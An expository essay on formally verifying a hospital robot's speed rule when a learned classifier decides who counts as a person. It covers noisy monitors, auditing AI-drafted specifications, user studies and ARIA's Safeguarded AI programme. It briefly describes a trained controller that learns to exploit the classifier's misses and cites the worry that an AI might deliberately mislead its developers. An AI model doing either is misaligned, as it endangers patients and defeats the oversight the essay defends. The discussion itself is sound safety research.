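They also proved a limit that no gate can escape. Take two states that need different decisions, such as a pile of bedding, which the robot may pass at full speed, and a patient under a blanket, whom it may not. Let δ be the total variation between what the sensors report in the two cases, β the chance that the gate refuses full speed past the bedding, and a the chance that it permits full speed past the patient. Then

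a + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensors cannot tell the two apart, δ is 0. A gate that lets the robot pass bedding at full speed 95% of the time will then also let it pass the patient at full speed at least 95% of the time. Better software cannot change this, but the hospital can buy a sensor that detects body heat, keep bedding out of the corridor so that the robot can treat any pile as a patient, or make the robot slow down for both.

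### Monitoring with noisy readings

Engineers may still hope that a monitor can at least establish afterwards whether the robot obeyed its rule. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for determining which conclusions a monitor's readings can support when they may be lost, repeated, swapped or corrupted before they reach it. The results apply to the robot if a classifier error is treated as a corrupted reading.

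Suppose that at most l readings are corrupted. To be certain that an event happened at least k times, the monitor must detect it k + l times, because up to l of the detections may be false. Ferguson and colleagues proved that any more sensitive test would lose this certainty. If the monitor detects the event fewer than k times, we can conclude only that it happened fewer than k + l times. With l = 3, four detections of "person near and robot fast" prove that the robot broke its rule at least once. If there are no detections, the robot may still have broken the rule up to three times.

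An "always" rule fails if it is broken once, so if even one reading may be corrupted, a clean record cannot prove that the robot obeyed the rule. A monitor that waits for certainty before acting is also a poor safety device, because with l = 3 it would ignore the first three sightings. The robot should brake at the first sighting and accept some unnecessary stops. But a monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would interrupt the robot every ten seconds on average, and staff would soon want to switch it off.

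Combining channels that fail in different ways can recover some certainty. In one of the theorems, one channel may swap two neighbouring readings and another may corrupt a single reading. If both report the same sequence of distinct events, every reading except the last is reliable. This is a good argument for giving the robot a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper instead of a second camera with a similar network.

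All of these results assume a known limit, l, on the number of corrupted readings. Such a limit is reasonable for a radio link that occasionally drops a message, but classifier errors cluster, so l must be at least the number of readings in the longest encounter with someone the classifier does not recognise. At ten readings a second, a robot that spends five seconds within two metres of such a patient produces fifty wrong readings in a row, and the monitor would need 51 sightings to be certain of a single violation.

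## Whether the judgment is hidden, and whether people can audit it

If an auditor asks what the robot's rule counts as a person, the most exact answer the engineers can give is the classifier's weights. A critic of formal guarantees can build an argument on this:

1. A formal guarantee deserves more trust than a good test record because people can inspect the assumptions behind it.
2. Some of the assumptions behind the robot's guarantee are network weights, and others are AI drafts that nobody has read closely.
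3. Nobody has inspected the judgments in those weights and drafts.
4. The guarantee therefore borrows part of its authority from assumptions that people did inspect.

On this view, formal methods move unexamined judgment from the robot's behaviour into the premises of a proof, where it looks more credible.

Premise 1 leaves out that a proof also covers every state in the model, which no amount of testing can do, even if nobody can read the weights. If *near* is right, the robot slows down for every combination of positions and speeds that the model allows. The charge therefore applies only to the proof's premises. It gives the hospital a reason to demand separate evidence for each learned premise, but not to reject the proof.

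### Which criticisms concern learning

Andrew Dickson argues against formal guarantees more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann quotes him at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and calls his post and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* the two most substantive critiques she knows. Some of Dickson's points would hold even if no part of the system were learned. For example, he observes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, so a defective transistor could still have made the landing fail. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Learning doesn't make this harder, because a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file can show that the machine's network is the one the engineers tested, although the hardware still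 needs checking.

Dickson objects that a guarantee about the world needs detailed data on initial conditions, and Ammann again replies that a model can leave some values open. The objection is stronger for learned components. The hospital robot uses a classifier to locate people in its camera images, so the classifier supplies new initial conditions with every frame. When the classifier misses a patient, the robot's software has no value to leave open, because it has no record that anyone is there.

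Dickson also expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as he expected, but it has also become good at drafting models of software. Models of people are still difficult. Ammann considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do and their differences don't average out. She suggests electrical grids and supply chains as better uses. By that standard, the hospital robot is a hard case. The objection is weaker for a grid controller, because instruments can measure voltage without a trained classifier.

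### "Every method rests on assumptions"

Like Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and they write that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". A company that relies on testing also assumes its tests resemble real use, but it may never write that assumption down.

This is a good reply to someone who prefers testing, but it is weaker against the charge about learned parts, because people can name an assumption without spelling it out. "The classifier behind *near* is right on this ward" is an example. Nobody can state which images count as showing a person, which spelling out that assumption would require.

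Still, naming a learned component helps people audit it. After a collision, an engineer can run *near* on the recorded frames and see whether it failed. If a single network had turned camera images directly into wheel speeds, she would have no separate component to check. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for more than names. They write that people must be able to trust the world model, which should therefore ideally be interpretable, and they call it a serious issue that learned reward models usually aren't. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose leaving people's behaviour unspecified, but this doesn't settle who counts as a person.

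### Human experts also rely on tacit judgment

The defender can also reply that learned parts replace human judgment that was no more explicit. The engineer who chose the cap on walking speed, for example, probably couldn't give a complete rule for that decision. Ammann describes a similar choice in the simulator used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The modellers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although no proof bounds the error.

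People also differ over what a plain sentence requires. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked people to translate short sentences into temporal logic. One was "Blue will turn on", which was intended to mean that a blue light is on now or at some later time. Some people also required the light to be off first, which is just as sensible. In a round with 57 students, 18 translations were right for a reading other than the intended one. Many others were wrong. The error rate was 47% for these students and 28% for 29 researchers who already knew the logic. A rule written by an expert may therefore need as much checking as an AI draft.

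However, *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, gives reasons why relying on software's judgment differs from relying on a colleague's. Dykstra grants that organisations have always depended on knowledge that only some of their members have, and argues that this is tolerable because institutions have grown up around human judgment. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned and sanctioned, works at a speed reviewers can follow, and tends to say when she is unsure. An outsider has to deceive her to influence her decision, whereas anyone who can alter what an AI agent reads may be able to steer it.

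Most of this carries over to the classifier. An annotator who left covered patients unmarked can explain why and change her practice the same afternoon. The network trained on her labels can't explain anything, and a manufacturer may install it in a thousand robots, which then all miss the same patients. But the network is easier to test, because engineers can run it on 100,000 images overnight and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with a nurse. Human tacit judgment is a fair standard for how explicit a safety argument can be, but that doesn't show that a network's judgment has the same protections.

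### Confining the judgment to one predicate

A better reply is that the learned judgment has a definite place in the argument. Because the proof uses *near* only as a symbol, engineers can test the classifier separately and replace it with a better one without proving the theorem again. This is an advantage over a network that does everything.

The advantage shrinks if another part of the system is optimised against the classifier, much as a planner can exploit a world model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Suppose engineers train the controller to deliver medicines quickly while obeying the rule, and the classifier judges *near* from camera images during training. The controller then saves time whenever the classifier misses someone, so training favours routes and approach angles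 where misses are common. The classifier would still score well on ordinary test images. Engineers can avoid this by training and verifying the controller with people's true positions, which a simulator can supply.

Replacing the classifier can change what the rule protects even if the rule's text stays the same, because two networks with the same error rate may disagree about reflections, covered patients or people behind glass. The hospital should therefore review a new classifier as it would an amendment to the rule. Learned dynamics are harder to confine because the verifier uses them at every step of the proof, so replacing the movement network means running the verification again.

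### Keeping people in charge of the model

Ammann wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts with world modelling rather than take it over completely. An AI might, for example, point out surprising consequences of a draft model so that people notice what is missing. She argues that if AI took over, errors would pass straight into the model, including any introduced by an AI system that was deliberately misleading its developers. Ideally, the formal models would remain "fully human auditable".

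This accepts the critic's standard and tries to meet it. It would keep uninterpreted networks out of the world model, while allowing AI-drafted text on the condition that people can audit it. "Auditable" can mean at least four things:

- **Readable:** a person can see the content in a notation with a defined meaning.
- **Understood:** a person can tell what it implies, including in cases she hasn't seen.
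- **Testable:** someone can compare its output with the right answer in enough cases.
- **Attributable:** a named person or organisation answers for it and has to correct it if it is wrong.

| Part | Readable | Understood | Testable | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predicate (*near*) | No | Only through examples | Yes, against people's labels | Only if someone accepts responsibility |
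| Learned dynamics (movement network) | No | Slightly, through properties such as a cap on predicted speed | Yes, against recorded movements | Only if someone accepts responsibility |
| AI-drafted world model | Yes | Depends on the reader | Partly, against recordings | Only if someone adopts the draft |
| AI-drafted rule | Yes | Depends on the reader | Only through cases that people judge | Only if someone adopts the draft |

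Engineers can score the movement network against what people did next, but they can't interpret its weights. The drafted rule is readable to anyone who knows the notation, but no recording shows what it ought to require. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, explains that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Mathematics doesn't establish who is responsible for any of the four parts. For example, the annotators, the developer of the pretrained network and the engineers who chose the threshold all contributed to *near*, and each could plausibly blame the others.

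Ammann's reply needs drafts that people understand, and not merely ones they can read.

### How well people check explicit rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants saw a robot on a grid, playing capture the flag against opponents who never moved, and a rule in signal temporal logic that the robot's plans had to obey. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

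Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Guessing randomly among the three answers would have scored 33%, and approving everything would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules in the full set were valid.

Participants were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the robot to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They did better on valid rules, where they were right more often than wrong. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, so the notation wasn't the main obstacle. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had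 tested this on people.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making people show their work would improve the scores. Two groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering, either three winning paths to approve a rule or one losing path to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked that the paths obeyed the rule. A control group just answered. The overall score was 65%, where guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the control group's 62%, and drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Three winning paths are weak evidence that no losing path exists. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught.

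People also misread the logic itself. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to put formulas into English, students got 23% wrong in one round and 24% in another, and researchers got 15% wrong. A common mistake was to forget that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. An auditor who made this mistake might accept "the robot stays slow until nobody is near" without noticing that the formula also requires the person to leave eventually. When people translated English into formulas, the most frequent error was to leave out "always". Without it, the hospital's rule becomes *near* → *slow*, which constrains only the first moment of the trip. Greenman and colleagues began the project after attending a research talk where the speaker made a mistake in introducing the logic and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

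In the most recent of these experiments, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*) showed 86 Python programmers short functions together with AI-written assertions, which are rules that the function's output has to satisfy. Each of 26 functions had one correct and one incorrect assertion. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. More experienced programmers did no better.

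For one function, which returns the elements two lists share, 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it, although it fails whenever the first list contains a shared element twice. English explanations didn't help overall. Participants were less accurate with explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. A hospital manager who reads an AI's summary of an AI's rule is in a similar position.

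These assertions came from older models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The incorrect assertions were too strict somewhere, so running the function would expose many of them, whereas a rule that is too weak raises no alarm. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch.

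### When auditing works better

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People with no training in logic used a purpose-built interface to read and write temporal-logic queries about an AI agent's behaviour, and they beat the study's threshold on every question. However, some struggled with constraints on what happens between the start and the end of a behaviour, which matter most in a safety rule.

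*AuXSpec* (2026) shows what an expert can find with enough time. One of its authors read 300 reference problems, written in the proof language Lean, and compared each with its English description without any help from AI. The project confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 of them found by this reading. In 14 problems the specification itself was wrong. The reader caught 12 of these, including nine for which a theorem had already been proved about the wrong statement. Proof attempts exposed five, three of which the reader had also caught. If the reader catches about three in five such errors, there were around 20 in total and about six are still undiscovered. The numbers are too small for a firm estimate, but careful reading seems to find many errors and miss some.

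Differences between the tasks in these studies may explain much of the gap. Siu and colleagues asked people to consider every behaviour that a rule allows, which verifiers do well and people do badly. The *AuXSpec* reader compared one text with another. Similarly, Kaufman and colleagues found that the assertions programmers judged most accurately were mostly ones they could match clause by clause against the description. This suggests that software should search for behaviours and people should judge them one at a time.

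Some tools already do this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that generates example behaviours for a formula. Its authors have backgrounds in logic and still found the debugger useful for making their own formulas match what they meant. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people examples, and asking them which of several rules is right instead of whether a single rule is right. Roy and Huang's questioning method follows a similar principle but still needs to be tested with real users.

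AI can also help decide what people should read first. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), language models judged whether generated specifications contained an error and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 64% of 405 cases. The models flagged too many errors, which is acceptable for screening but not for a final judgment. *Intent Formalization* reports that simpler automatic checks found five faulty specifications in a set that people had already labelled.

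The examples for the hospital should include camera frames. If the manager sees only a diagram with a dot for each person, she can judge the rule about speed but can't check who was counted as a person. If she sees a frame where *near* is false and a patient is lying under a blanket, she can object to the classifier too.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA, which funds the Safeguarded AI programme that Dalrymple started, now treats this kind of review as a research problem of its own. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that by late November Dalrymple had called off the selection of a team to build specialised AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. ARIA put the effort into a broader open-source toolkit for mathematical assurance instead.

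Nora Ammann has since become programme director. In her May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, she writes that £18 million moved to the toolkit. She also drops the hope of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", and aims to make society more resilient. By then ARIA had fully funded the work on tools but still had money to allocate for applications.

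The revised thesis predicts that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which concedes the critic's main point. One strand of the programme therefore covers tools that help people state their requirements, including "when knowledge is tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties". It also covers auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another strand covers how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, and which institutions can hold the users of verified systems to account.

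The thesis identifies the right problems, but it only sets out aims. The experiments above suggest a demanding test for them. People who use the tools should reject many more flawed rules than people who don't, and be less confident when they are wrong. Tools for tacit knowledge may also deliver less than explicit rules. A nurse who looks at pairs of images and picks the ones where the robot should slow down supplies better labels, but she still hasn't stated what her choices have in common. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI can help the programme, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

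The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall. A rule about which messages may pass refers to addresses and keys that software can check exactly, so it needs few or no learned predicates. Starting there makes sense, but it postpones the hardest form of the problem. The thesis still lists robots in human environments as a possible application.

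### A learned part in a safety case

Until people can read what *near* means, the hospital can at least record what it is relying on. Engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A learned part can appear in it as a separate claim, with its own evidence and an owner. Dykstra lists six conditions for making partial understanding accountable, and they work well as the fields of such an entry. An invented one for *near* might read:

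| Condition | Entry for *near* |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and stated assumptions | On wards 3 and 4, version 2.1 misses a person within two metres in at most one encounter in 10,000. The bedding is plain, and covered patients count as people. |
| Inspectable evidence | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, with the images, labels and labelling instructions on file |
| Assigned responsibility | The hospital's head of robotics |
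| Visible unknowns | No tests with patients lying on the floor at night |
| Possible action | If the claim is in doubt, the robot stays below 0.5 m/s everywhere |
| Maintenance over time | The claim lapses when the network, the camera or the bedding changes |

The entry gives people something definite to dispute, though it doesn't make the classifier any more readable. A nurse who doesn't know the mathematics can point out that patients do fall at night, and the head of robotics then has to order more tests or restrict the robot's hours. The entry also shows where the classifier's number in the overall risk calculation came from.

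An entry like this can go out of date without anyone noticing. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", roughly how long a claim stays in force after one of its assumptions has failed. If the laundry switches to patterned blankets on Monday and the hospital suspends the claim on Friday, the latency is four days. At 200 people a day, the robot passes 800 people in that time under a claim that no longer applies. The laundry manager probably doesn't know that the safety case mentions blankets, so the owner needs a way to hear about such changes and the authority to slow the robot down the same day.
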